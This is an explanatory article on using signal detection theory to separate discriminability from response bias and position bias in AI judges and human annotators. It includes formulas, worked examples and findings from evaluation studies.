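# Separating response bias from discriminability in AI judges and human annotators

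## What does signal detection theory separate in a judge's verdicts?

In AI research, a judge is a person or a model that rates the output of an AI system or chooses between two outputs. The first judges were people, usually paid annotators who followed written instructions. Large language models, which are programs trained on text, now do much of this work because human judgment of open-ended text is expensive to buy in bulk. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, use the word "judge" for both people and models, and note that the choice of judge matters because the verdicts inform assessments of what a model can do and decisions about its release. However, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a language model as a judge explicitly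 validated it against human judgment.

Judges mostly work in one of two formats. In the pointwise format, the judge sees one answer and accepts it, rejects it, or gives it a score. In the pairwise format, it sees two answers and names the better one. According to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the pairwise format has drawn attention for evaluating models automatically and for training them on AI feedback. Some pairwise set-ups, such as the one in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), let the judge declare a tie, while forced-choice set-ups require it to pick one answer.

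In both formats, a judge can give a wrong verdict because it cannot see the difference in quality or because it leans toward one response regardless of quality. A table of errors counts an accepted flawed proof the same way whether the judge overlooked the flaw or accepts nearly everything. Signal detection theory measures the two causes separately. It grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, and psychologists adopted it for experiments on seeing and hearing. David Green and John Swets gave it a standard treatment in a 1966 book.

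### From noisy evidence to a verdict

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the model with a walker on a foggy night who hears something like footsteps, sees a faint outline, and thinks somebody is approaching. The theory assumes that all this evidence combines into a single number, which is larger on average when somebody is there than when nobody is. For a judge of answers, the number is how good the answer looks.

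That number varies even among answers of the same true quality, partly because some correct answers are clumsy and some wrong ones are fluent, and partly because the judge itself is inconsistent. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models that read both images and text to decide whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. When they reran the same judge on the same record, with moderate randomness in its output, 6% to 9% of the verdicts flipped.

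Good answers vary in how good they look to the judge, and so do bad ones. The simplest version of the theory assumes that both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, and that the curve for good answers is centered on a higher value. Where the curves overlap, no rule can sort good answers from bad ones without error.

To reach a verdict, the judge needs a cut-off on this scale, called the criterion. It accepts every answer that looks better than the criterion and rejects the rest. If good answers are the target, accepting a good answer is a hit and rejecting one is a miss, while accepting a bad answer is a false alarm and rejecting one is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of bad answers that it accepts. These two rates describe all four outcomes, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the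 correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

The criterion can move without the two curves moving. According to Landy, it moves mainly because of expectations and payoffs. Someone who expects a friend will more readily take a shape in the fog for a person. For an airport screener, missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless suitcase, which is a reason to set a low threshold for suspicion, but the rarity of bombs is a reason to set a high one. A criterion away from the middle is therefore not necessarily a mistake, because it may be the right response to the consequences of each kind of error or to a pool in which most answers are good.

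### Two numbers from two rates

The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their common standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), is the judge's discriminability, written d' and pronounced "d-prime". The position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the peaks is c, the measure of response bias. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a study of when language models decide to act, give the formulas for curves of equal spread:

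d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z(p) gives the point that has a proportion p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. Thus z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

Judge A accepts 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. Since 90% of the good answers fall above the criterion, the criterion must be 1.28 standard deviations below the good answers' mean. Since 40% of the bad answers also fall above it, it must be 0.25 standard deviations above the bad answers' mean. The two means are therefore 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 standard deviations apart, and this distance is d'. An unbiased criterion would be halfway between the means, about 0.77 above the bad answers' mean. Judge A's criterion is about half a standard deviation lower, so c is −0.51.

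Judge B accepts 60% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. The same calculation again gives a d' of 1.53, with c at +0.51. The two judges distinguish good answers from bad ones equally well but use different thresholds for accepting them.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted (H) | 90% | 60% |
| Bad answers accepted (F) | 40% | 10% |
| Discriminability (d') | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.51 | +0.51 |
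| Accuracy when 50% of answers are good | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy when 90% are good | 87% | 63% |
| Accuracy when 10% are good | 63% | 87% |

z has no finite value at 0 or 1, so the formulas can't be used for a judge that accepts every good answer in the sample or rejects every bad one. A common fix, given by Landy, is to add half a trial to each of the four outcome counts before computing the rates.

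### The ROC curve

Judges A and B could be the same judge using two different criteria. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the results of every possible criterion, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. The curve starts in the bottom-left corner, where the criterion is so strict that the judge accepts nothing. As the criterion loosens, good answers start to pass before many bad ones do, so the curve climbs steeply. It flattens as more bad answers pass, and ends in the top-right corner, where the judge accepts everything. The criterion determines a judge's position on the curve, while discriminability, measured by d', determines which curve the judge is on. A higher d' moves the whole curve toward the top-left corner, where a perfect judge would be, and a d' of zero puts it on the diagonal.

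Judge A has a 90% hit rate and a 40% false-alarm rate. Judge B has a 60% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, which puts it lower on the same ROC curve. The two judges therefore discriminate equally well and differ only in response bias. The unbiased point on that curve lies between them, at about 78% hits and 22% false alarms.

A single acceptance rate for each kind of answer gives one point on the judge's ROC curve, and the analyst must rely on the equal-spread assumption for the rest. If the judge instead rates its confidence from 1 to 5, the analyst can count only a 5 as acceptance, then a 4 or a 5, and so on, and each cutoff gives another point. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such cutoffs because the default thresholds of two judges give arbitrary points on two different curves. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the fuller version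 of the theory, which lets the two evidence distributions differ in spread, to three language models answering factual questions. It also tests whether temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, shifts only the criterion. A higher temperature moved the criterion and also raised discriminability. A setting that seems to change only bias may therefore change both, so the analyst has to estimate them separately to find out.

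### Why accuracy and agreement mix the two

Judges A and B both score 75% on a balanced set, so their accuracy doesn't show that they make opposite errors. If 90% of the answers are good, judge A scores 87% and judge B scores 63%, although neither judge has changed. If 90% are bad, the two scores are swapped.

Correcting for chance agreement does not remove the dependence on how common each class is. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for the agreement between two sets of labels, subtracts the agreement expected from the two overall acceptance rates. Scored against the true labels, judges A and B both have a kappa of 0.50 on balanced data. When 90% of the answers are good, A's kappa falls to 0.41 and B's to 0.20. Collot and colleagues object to using kappa to choose judges for this reason.

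They prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of good and bad answers that a judge gets right. It stays at 75% for judges A and B whatever the mix of good and bad answers, but it still depends on the criterion. A judge with the same d' of 1.53 and an unbiased criterion would score 78%, while one so strict that it accepted only 1% of bad answers would accept about 21% of good ones and score 60%. Dong and colleagues found two real models with nearly equal balanced accuracy but very different behavior. On When2Call, a test of whether a model knows when to use an external tool, gemma-2-9b scored 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

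Judges with nearly equal accuracy can also differ widely in discriminability. Sun and colleagues built a hard set of 284 computer tasks, mostly from cases on which their human annotators had disagreed. The agents had completed 30% of the tasks. GPT-5 got 58.1% of the verdicts right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 59.2%. But GPT-5 accepted 43.0% of the successes and 35.4% of the failures, for a d' of about 0.20, so it could barely tell them apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 90.7% of the successes and 54.5% of the failures, for a d' of about 1.21. Its errors came mainly from a readiness to accept, which lowers accuracy sharply when 70% of the tasks are failures. A rule that rejected every task unread would have scored about 70%, level with the best of the 27 judges.

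Confusing discriminability with the criterion leads to the wrong fix. Low discriminability calls for a more capable judge or better evidence, while a misplaced criterion calls for recalibration, which is usually cheaper. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit another model's recommendations, which came with more or less elaborate accounts of how it had reached them. From no account to the most elaborate one, the auditors' discriminability (d') rose from 2.42 to 2.68, but their pooled accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 because their criterion shifted and they rejected more sound work. Accuracy alone would have suggested that they had become worse at finding errors.

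The same mixture makes a judge's raw acceptance rate a poor estimate of how good a system is. Suppose one system gives good answers 60% of the time and another 80%. Judge A would accept 70% and 80% of their answers, and judge B 40% and 50%. Both judges shrink a true gap of 20 points to 10, because the measured gap equals the true gap times H − F, as Collot and colleagues show. Judge A's acceptance rates are 30 points higher than judge B's only because the two judges use different criteria. A lenient judge does not always overstate accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. Its acceptance rate overstates true accuracy when true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when true accuracy is above 75%.

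### What the sign of c means

Researchers define a hit differently, and the definition determines how to read c. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) count accepting a correct answer as a hit, as in the example of judges A and B, so a lower c means the judge accepts more readily. Chen and colleagues, in their audit of recommendations, count rejecting flawed work as a hit, so a lower c means the judge rejects more readily.

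When the target switches from good work to bad work, judge A's hit rate becomes 60% (the share of bad work it rejects) and its false-alarm rate becomes 10% (the share of good work it rejects). Discriminability is still 1.53, but c goes from −0.51 to +0.51 for the same verdicts. Landy's chapter gives another variant, which measures c from the mean of the noise curve (here, the bad answers) instead of the midpoint. On that scale, judge A is at +0.25, judge B is at +1.28, and the unbiased value is 0.77. A report that a judge has "a negative criterion" therefore means little unless the reader knows the target and the zero point.

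Even with both settled, values of c from different test sets are not directly comparable, because the midpoint depends on the items. Dong and colleagues raise this objection to criteria computed from ordinary yes-or-no labels, and Sun and colleagues' figures illustrate it. If accepting a success counts as a hit, GPT-5 has a c of about +0.03 on their full set and +0.28 on the hard one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 goes from −0.55 to −0.72. The judges and instructions were the same for both sets, so the shifts need not mean that either model became more or less strict. Comparisons of c are safest between judges or conditions on the same items.

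### Leniency and position bias

Leniency is response bias toward acceptance, or toward high scores, when a judge sees items one at a time. If accepting good work counts as a hit, a lenient judge has a c below zero. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls this "agreeableness bias" when a judge recognises most correct outputs as correct but catches few of the incorrect ones. Psychometricians, who study tests and raters, call the opposite of leniency severity. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found that language models differed systematically from human raters in severity when both rated hate speech.

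Some measures called leniency behave quite differently from c. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances. They had ten models judge whether answers to difficult questions were correct, in 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort. Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%, but on questions where nearly all the combinations agreed, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false acceptance, while GPT-5.5 made no false acceptances. The majority verdict served as the correct label for those questions, so an "error" there is a disagreement with the majority. The measure also depends on the proportion of good answers. Judge A is the more lenient of the two example judges, but its leniency by this definition falls from 80% when half the answers are good to 31% when 90% are, which would make it look strict.

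A negative c may reflect a low standard for good work or a preference for one answer word, and c alone does not distinguish them. Dong and colleagues separated these two causes in 16 models by reversing some questions so that "No" was the answer in favour of acting. In four models, a preference for "No" accounted for nearly all of the apparent reluctance to act. The other twelve were still reluctant once the researchers had removed that preference.

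In pairwise comparisons, position bias is also a shift in the criterion. The natural rule is to pick whichever answer looks better, which means comparing the difference in how good the two look with a criterion of zero. A judge with position bias has moved that criterion, so the answer in one position must look better by some margin before the judge will choose it. To reuse the formulas, let the target be "the first answer is better". The hit rate is then how often the judge picks the first answer when it is better, and the false-alarm rate is how often it picks the first answer when the second is better. A judge with rates of 90% and 40% has the same d' and c as judge A, and its bias favours the first answer. Showing each pair in both orders supplies the two rates.

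Landy points out that people favour one of the two intervals or places in a forced choice, though psychologists have often called the format "bias-free" because it has no "yes" response to favour. Without such a bias, the theory predicts that the share of correct forced choices equals the area under the pointwise ROC curve. For judges A and B that area is 0.86, so either should pick the good answer 86% of the time when shown one good and one bad answer side by side. This prediction assumes that the noise in the two evaluations is independent and that the judge evaluates an answer the same way whether or not another is shown beside it. A bias toward one position lowers the share of correct choices, but it can raise the share and make a weak judge look good if the better answer is in that position more often than not.

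## How do two presentation orders separate discrimination from position bias?

A judge that sees a pair once and names the first answer may have found it better, or may favor whatever comes first. Showing the pair again in reverse order helps to tell these apart, because a judge that prefers the answer will tend to name it again, while one that prefers the first slot will tend to name the other answer. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three language models compare each prompt's candidate answers in pairs without reversing the order. The earlier-listed answer was always in slot A, and the answer with the best record won. Listing order had almost no relation to quality, so with four candidates, each place in the list should have produced about 25% of the winners. Instead, the first-listed answer won 67.5% of the time with Nemotron as the judge, and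 the last-listed answer won 44.6% of the time with DeepSeek.

### The forced-choice model

A pairwise judge picks the first answer with probability p1 when the better answer is first, and with probability p2 when it is second. With "the first answer is better" again as the target, p1 is the judge's hit rate and p2 is its false-alarm rate. To measure these rates, an analyst has to know which answer is better.

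The model treats how good each answer looks to the judge as a noisy value. The worse answer's value has a mean of 0 and the better answer's has a mean of d', each with a standard deviation of 1. The judge subtracts the second answer's value from the first's, so the difference averages d' when the better answer is first and −d' when it is second. If the noise in the two values is independent, their variances add up to 2, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. In units of that standard deviation, the average difference is d'/√2 in the first case and −d'/√2 in the second.

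Position bias adds a constant, b, in favour of the first answer, whichever answer that is. The judge picks the first answer when the total is above zero, which gives:

p1 = Φ(d'/√2 + b)

p2 = Φ(−d'/√2 + b)

The function Φ is the inverse of z. Applying z to both equations leaves two sums. Subtracting one from the other removes b, and adding them removes d':

d' = [z(p1) − z(p2)] / √2

b = [z(p1) + z(p2)] / 2

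A positive b favours the first answer and a negative b favours the second, so b is the criterion c with its sign reversed. Georgeson's teaching note on signal detection theory, *Sensitivity and Bias*, gives the same formula for d' in a forced choice.

Landy derives the √2 from a plot with how good the first answer looks on one axis and how good the second looks on the other. Trials with the better answer first cluster around the point (d', 0), and trials with it second cluster around (0, d'). By Pythagoras, these points are √2 × d' apart, while the noise still has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so a pair gives the judge more information than a single answer does. The pairwise judge described earlier, with rates of 90% and 40%, has a z(H) − z(F) of 1.53. This is the distance between the two orders, so dividing it by √2 gives a d' of 1.08 in units of the noise in a single answer.

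This factor assumes that the judge evaluates the two answers separately and then subtracts, and psychologists disagree about whether people do that. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, reanalysed 17 experiments from three laboratories and found little support for the claim that forced choice is unbiased. They also rejected the √2 relation in an experiment of their own. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, got a result more favourable to the factor. They estimated how strong a visual signal had to be for the same observers to reach a d' of 1 in different tasks, and the average estimates from yes-or-no and forced-choice tasks differed by less than about 12%. There is no obvious reason to expect a language model that reads both answers in one prompt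 to evaluate them separately. However, the factor matters mainly when comparing a pairwise d' with a pointwise one. When comparing two pairwise judges, it divides both values of d' equally, so their ranking stays the same.

The formula for b has no √2 because bias does not convert from one task to the other. Macmillan and Creelman's handbook of detection theory explains that bias in judging single answers does not predict bias in judging pairs, in a passage reproduced in *Question about criterion in 2AFC designs* (Divenyi, 2013). A judge that is lenient with single answers may favour either position in a pair, or neither. Psychologists also call position bias "interval bias", as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* notes. Bradley-Terry models, which rank items by estimating a strength for each from paired comparisons, have a closely related term. According to *DIAL*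 (2026), a version that allows for display order dates from 1977.

### What averaging the two orders leaves out

Suppose a judge picks the first answer 95% of the time when the better one is first, and 45% of the time when the better one is second. Since z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.45) is −0.13, d' is 1.77/1.41, or 1.25, and b is 1.52/2, or 0.76. Multiplying b by √2 puts it on the same scale as d'. The advantage of being first is then about 1.07, compared with a quality gap of 1.25. When the better answer is second, the other answer's position advantage offsets most of that gap, so the judge picks the better answer only 55% of the time.

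The judge is right 75% of the time, averaged over both orders. A judge with the same d' and no bias would be right 81% of the time in either order. The bias adds 14 points to accuracy when the better answer is first and subtracts 26 when it is second. The gain is smaller than the loss because an unbiased judge makes few errors that the bias could correct and many narrowly correct choices that it could overturn.

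Averaging over the two orders is still useful for comparing two AI systems, because each system's answers appear first equally often and the bias favors neither, but it does not recover the judge's discriminability. An analyst who treated the 75% average as an unbiased judge's accuracy would calculate a d' of 0.95, about a quarter below the true value of 1.25. With the same true d', a b of 1.5 would reduce average accuracy to 63%, and a b of 3 would reduce it to 51%, about what guessing would produce.

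*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) treats forced-choice accuracy as a measure of sensitivity alone, provided the observer does not favour any alternative beforehand, a condition that position bias violates.

Lesmes and colleagues point out that in a single order, bias can raise accuracy above chance even when d' is zero. A judge with a d' of zero and a b of 0.76 would be right 78% of the time if the better answer always came first, and 22% of the time if it always came second.

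### The four outcomes for a pair

The analyst can estimate p1 and p2 by showing each pair only once, with the better answer first in half of the pairs and second in the other half. Showing every pair in both orders also reveals how the two verdicts on a pair are related. The judge can pick the better answer twice, the worse answer twice, the first slot twice or the second slot twice. The last two outcomes are same-slot verdicts, or flips.

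If the two verdicts on a pair are independent, the share of each outcome is the product of two probabilities. The biased judge picks the better answer both times in 0.95 × 0.55 of pairs, or 52%, and the first slot both times in 0.95 × 0.45 of pairs, or 43%. The table compares this judge with two unbiased judges, one with the same d'.

| | Biased judge | Unbiased, same d' | Unbiased, lower d' |
|---|---|---|---|
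| Discriminability (d') | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.54 |
| Position bias (b) | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Better answer both times | 52% | 66% | 42% |
| Worse answer both times | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| First slot both times | 43% | 15% | 23% |
| Second slot both times | 3% | 15% | 23% |
| Flip rate, from unrounded shares | 46% | 31% | 46% |
| Average accuracy | 75% | 81% | 65% |

The unbiased judge with a d' of 1.25 flips on 31% of pairs because noise alone can change its verdict between presentations. The biased judge flips on 46%, as does the unbiased judge with a d' of 0.54, which is much worse at telling good answers from bad ones. These two judges therefore can't be distinguished by flip rate alone.

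The split between the two kinds of flip distinguishes the biased judge from the unbiased ones. The biased judge picks the first slot in both orders for 43% of pairs and the second slot in both orders for 3%, an imbalance of 40 percentage points. The imbalance is zero for both unbiased judges.

The imbalance also has a practical advantage over the flip rate because it does not depend on the verdicts being independent. Over both orders, the judge picks the first slot an average of p1 + p2 times per pair. A first-first pair contributes two such picks, a pair with a consistent winner contributes one, and a second-second pair contributes none. The share of first-first pairs minus the share of second-second pairs therefore equals p1 + p2 − 1, which is 0.40 for the biased judge, however the two verdicts on a pair are related.

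Independence is a strong assumption because some of what the model treats as noise belongs to the answers themselves. A wrong answer may be unusually fluent, for example, and it is just as fluent in the other slot. Suppose all the noise is of this kind. The unbiased judge with a d' of 1.25 would then pick the better answer twice in 81% of pairs and the worse answer twice in 19%. The biased judge would pick the better answer twice in 55% of pairs, the worse answer twice in 5% and the first slot twice in 40%. The flip rate would fall from 31% to zero for the unbiased judge and from 46% to 40% for the biased judge, even though p1, p2, d' and b would stay the same for both. A flip rate therefore cannot be converted into d' or b without knowing how much of the noise stays the same when the answers are swapped.

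### Consistency, fairness and stability

Researchers who study AI judges usually report summaries of these outcomes instead of d' and b. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) defines three summaries that apply to both pairs and longer lists, and measures them for 15 models on two sets of tasks.

Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. In a forced choice it equals 1 minus the flip rate, so it falls when discriminability is low, when bias is strong in either direction, and when more of the judge's noise changes between orders. The biased judge in the table scores 0.55, compared with 0.69 for the unbiased judge with the same d'. A pair also counts as consistent if the judge prefers the worse answer in both orders.

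Preference fairness is meant to measure the direction of the bias. It runs from −1, when the judge always picks the first slot, to +1, when it always picks the second. The published formula multiplies the number of second-second pairs by their share of all flips, subtracts the same product for first-first pairs, and rescales the result. For a forced choice with s second-second pairs and f first-first pairs, the difference before rescaling is s²/(s + f) − f²/(s + f) = s − f. Preference fairness is therefore the share of second-second pairs minus the share of first-first pairs. This equals 1 − p1 − p2, the imbalance described above with its sign reversed. It is −0.40 for the biased judge and zero for both unbiased ones.

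Position consistency alone does not measure how much a judge favors one slot over the other. When Shi and colleagues tested judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5-Turbo both had a position consistency of 0.70, but preference fairness was 0.22 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.06 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. If the judges could not declare a tie, as the paper's description of its methods indicates, Claude 3 Opus picked the second slot in both orders for about 26% of pairs and the first slot in both orders for about 4%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were about 18% and 12%.

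The sign of preference fairness gives the direction of b, but its size also depends on discriminability. With b fixed at 0.76, preference fairness is −0.55 when d' is 0, −0.40 when d' is 1.25 and only −0.08 when d' is 3. On easy pairs the better answer wins in either position, so a judge can look fairer on an easier test even if its bias hasn't changed.

Shi and colleagues found that judges were generally more consistent, and to a lesser extent fairer, when the quality gap between the answers was larger. The model predicts both, but part of the result is built into their measure of the gap. They defined the gap as the distance between 50% and a system's win rate under the judge's own verdicts, with a flip counting as half a win. Frequent flips therefore pull every win rate toward 50%. A gap of 0.4, or a win rate of 90%, is possible only if the judge is consistent on at least 80% of the pairs.

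Repetition stability measures how often the judge gives the same verdict when shown the same prompt in the same order again. The researchers ran each prompt three times at temperature 1, took the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, and averaged these shares over prompts. The measure depends on the randomness of a single run and gives little information about d' or b. A judge that always picks the first slot gets a perfect score. One that tosses a fair coin would average 0.75 over three runs, so 0.75 is a very poor score.

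We can still use stability to estimate how many flips come from randomness in the output. With two possible verdicts and three runs, two runs on the same prompt disagree with probability 2 × (1 − stability). GPT-4 had a stability of 0.97 on MT-Bench, so repeating a prompt would change its verdict about 6% of the time, but swapping the answers changed it for 18% of pairs. GPT-4o's stability rounded to 1.00, but swapping the answers changed its verdict for 24% of pairs. Shi and colleagues conclude that the position bias of capable judges is not random variation.

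That conclusion holds for the randomness that comes from rerunning an identical prompt. But swapping the answers also changes the prompt, and a model's verdict on a close pair might change after any edit, even one that leaves the order alone. Rerunning the prompt can't detect this sensitivity, but rewording the instructions while keeping the answers in place could. GPT-4's flips on MT-Bench were almost evenly split between the slots, with a preference fairness of 0.02. That could mean that GPT-4 is sensitive to small changes in a prompt, or that it favours the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. A single value of b, estimated over the whole test, would be close to zero in both cases.

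### Graded verdicts

Some judges also say how much better the preferred answer is. Gondara and colleagues offered five verdicts, from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and coded them as +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2. For these they used a simpler, additive model. Let q be the judge's preference for a particular answer and b its preference for slot A. With that answer in slot A the verdict is q + b, and with it in slot B the verdict is −q + b, which gives:

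q = (forward − reverse) / 2

b = (forward + reverse) / 2

If the judge calls an answer much better when it is in slot A (+2) and declares a tie when it is in slot B (0), then q and b are both 1, so half of the apparent preference in the first verdict came from the slot. Combining the two orders removes the bias from q here because the calculation uses the strength of each preference. A forced choice doesn't record that strength, only which slot the judge picked.

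The researchers applied the model to 500 answers per judge. They compared each answer in both orders with an "anchor", another answer to the same prompt that GPT-4 had scored somewhat above the middle of the group.

| Judge | Preference for the answer over the anchor (q) | Bias toward slot A (b) | Correlation of q with GPT-4's quality gap | Ties when the anchor faced itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
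| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.52 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.16 | −0.33 | 0.37 | 99.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.07 | +0.89 | 0.10 | 42.3% |

DeepSeek and Qwen leaned toward slot B by a third of a step, and Nemotron leaned toward slot A by almost a full step. The 95% confidence intervals for b extended about 0.1 on either side of each estimate, so the difference in direction is not sampling error.

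The average q does not measure discriminability. It is negative for all three judges because the anchor was usually the better answer. If the anchor were better only half the time, a judge that could tell the answers apart perfectly might still have an average near zero. To see whether preferences followed quality, the researchers correlated each answer's q with the difference between GPT-4's scores for that answer and the anchor. Nemotron's correlation of 0.10 suggests that its verdicts had little to do with quality as GPT-4 scored it. The researchers did not compare the verdicts with human labels.

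The additive model assumes that the five verdicts form an interval scale, on which the step from a tie to "slightly better" is as large as the step from "slightly better" to "much better". It can also be inaccurate at the ends of the scale, as Gondara and colleagues acknowledge. If the true q is 2 and the true b is 1, the forward verdict should be +3, but the judge can give at most +2. The reverse verdict is −1, so the formulas return 1.5 for q and 0.5 for b, which are both too low. This b is measured in steps of the verdict scale, so it cannot be compared with a b from the forced-choice model, which is measured in units of noise.

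The last column of the table comes from a separate check in which the judges compared the anchor with an exact copy of itself 4,000 times. Any verdict other than a tie must come from position. Nemotron's average verdict was +0.92 toward slot A, almost the same as its b of +0.89 on real pairs. DeepSeek and Qwen nearly always declared a tie, although both had a b of −0.33 on real pairs. A bias of a third of a step may be too weak to move a verdict from a tie to "slightly better" when the answers are identical. Alternatively, these two judges may have recognised the copies, and their position bias may appear only when the answers differ.

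## Is position bias a fixed property of a judge?

Published measurements show that a judge's position bias changes with the task, the wording of the prompt and the letters that label the answers, and that it can reverse direction. The forced-choice model, however, gives each judge a single b. An analyst who estimates b on one set of pairs and uses it to correct verdicts on another assumes, against this evidence, that the bias has the same direction and size in both.

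### How large order effects are

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had three models judge 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 76.2% with Llama3-8B-Instruct. The judges could declare a tie, and a win in one order with a tie in the other counts as inconsistent, so these figures include more than reversed preferences.

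Position bias was already known when MT-Bench appeared in 2023, and newer models still have it. Lech Mazur (April 2026) announced a benchmark in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. Among pairs with decisive verdicts, the median model chose the other version when the order was swapped in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but only 55% of its pairs had decisive verdicts. Two versions of one story are hard to tell apart, so these rates are probably higher than the same models would show on ordinary pairs.

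The range is equally wide on other tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked the same slot in both orders for 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset, WP-Bench. *MedFabric* (2026), which asks judges to identify which of two medical answers is fabricated, reports that a Phi-family model picked the first answer 97% of the time.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges on MT-Bench by how far their share of first-slot choices is from 50% when each pair is shown in both orders. In a forced choice, this distance is half the gap between the percentage of pairs where the judge picks the first slot both times and the percentage where it picks the second slot both times. The distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which correspond to gaps of less than half a percentage point and 38 points. As with GPT-4's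 flips, a value near zero can also result when a judge favors the first slot on some pairs and the second slot on others.

### How much is sampling noise

Some flips come from randomness in a model's output. If position has no effect on a pair, the judge picks a given answer with the same probability p in either order, and two separate calls disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If the judge can also declare a tie, the limit is two-thirds. GPT-5.4's 66% and GPT-4o-mini's 78.7% are above the 50% limit, and Llama's 76.2% is above the two-thirds limit, so randomness alone cannot explain them. Randomness could in principle explain Mazur's median of 45%.

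Shi and colleagues measured this randomness by repeating identical calls. Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, do the same and correct for what they call "flipping noise". They assume that the judge has a settled verdict on each prompt and that a call returns the opposite one with probability q. The observed accuracy then mixes settled verdicts that came through with wrong ones that flipped into right ones, and solving for the settled accuracy gives:

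corrected accuracy = (observed accuracy − q) / (1 − 2q)

The researchers estimated q separately for each order, using five identical calls per prompt. GPT-4o's answers varied even at temperature 0, where its self-consistency (1 − q) on 1,000 pairs of summaries was 0.977 with the human-preferred summary first and 0.971 with it second. At temperature 0.7, the figures fell to 0.946 and 0.927.

A q of 3%, in line with GPT-4's stability of 0.97, accounts for flips on only about 6% of pairs. This randomness also hides a little of the position bias. If q is the same in both orders, the correction is to divide the imbalance by 0.94, so 40 points become 43. The formulas for d' and b don't need this correction because they already include the randomness in the judge's noise.

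The assumption that every pair has the same q is the weak point. A judge is more likely to change its verdict on a close pair than on an obvious one, and a uniform q can give impossible results. With a q of 3%, an observed accuracy of 98% becomes 101%.

Two other studies also suggest that sampling noise is the smaller part of the problem. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), where models judged edited videos, the human-made video won 55.6% of comparisons when it came first and 20.2% when it came second, but repeated runs in the same order were highly consistent. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to tell an original machine-learning research design from a copy with a planted flaw. When a model was right in only one order, its explanation in that order usually identified the flaw (92.0% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, as graded by another Claude model), which would not happen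 often if the model were guessing.

### Why hard pairs produce more flips

Feng and colleagues built an easy and a hard set of answers to the same 650 questions. Six models of very different ability wrote the easy set, while Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all of the hard set, so its answers were closer in quality. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard set. Even the best judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the hard cases, and human evaluators' inconsistency reached 33% on complex tasks.

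A judge with a constant b flips more often on harder pairs, so a higher flip rate on those pairs doesn't show that position bias grows with difficulty. The biased judge described earlier, with a b of 0.76 and a d' of 1.25, flips on 46% of pairs. With the same b and independent verdicts, it would flip on 9% if d' were 3 and on 65% if d' were 0. The unbiased judge's flip rate would change from 31% to 3% and 50% at those same values of d'.

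Tamba (2026) argues in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* that measuring position bias in multiple-choice tests with a single reshuffling of the options also mixes the bias with sampling noise.

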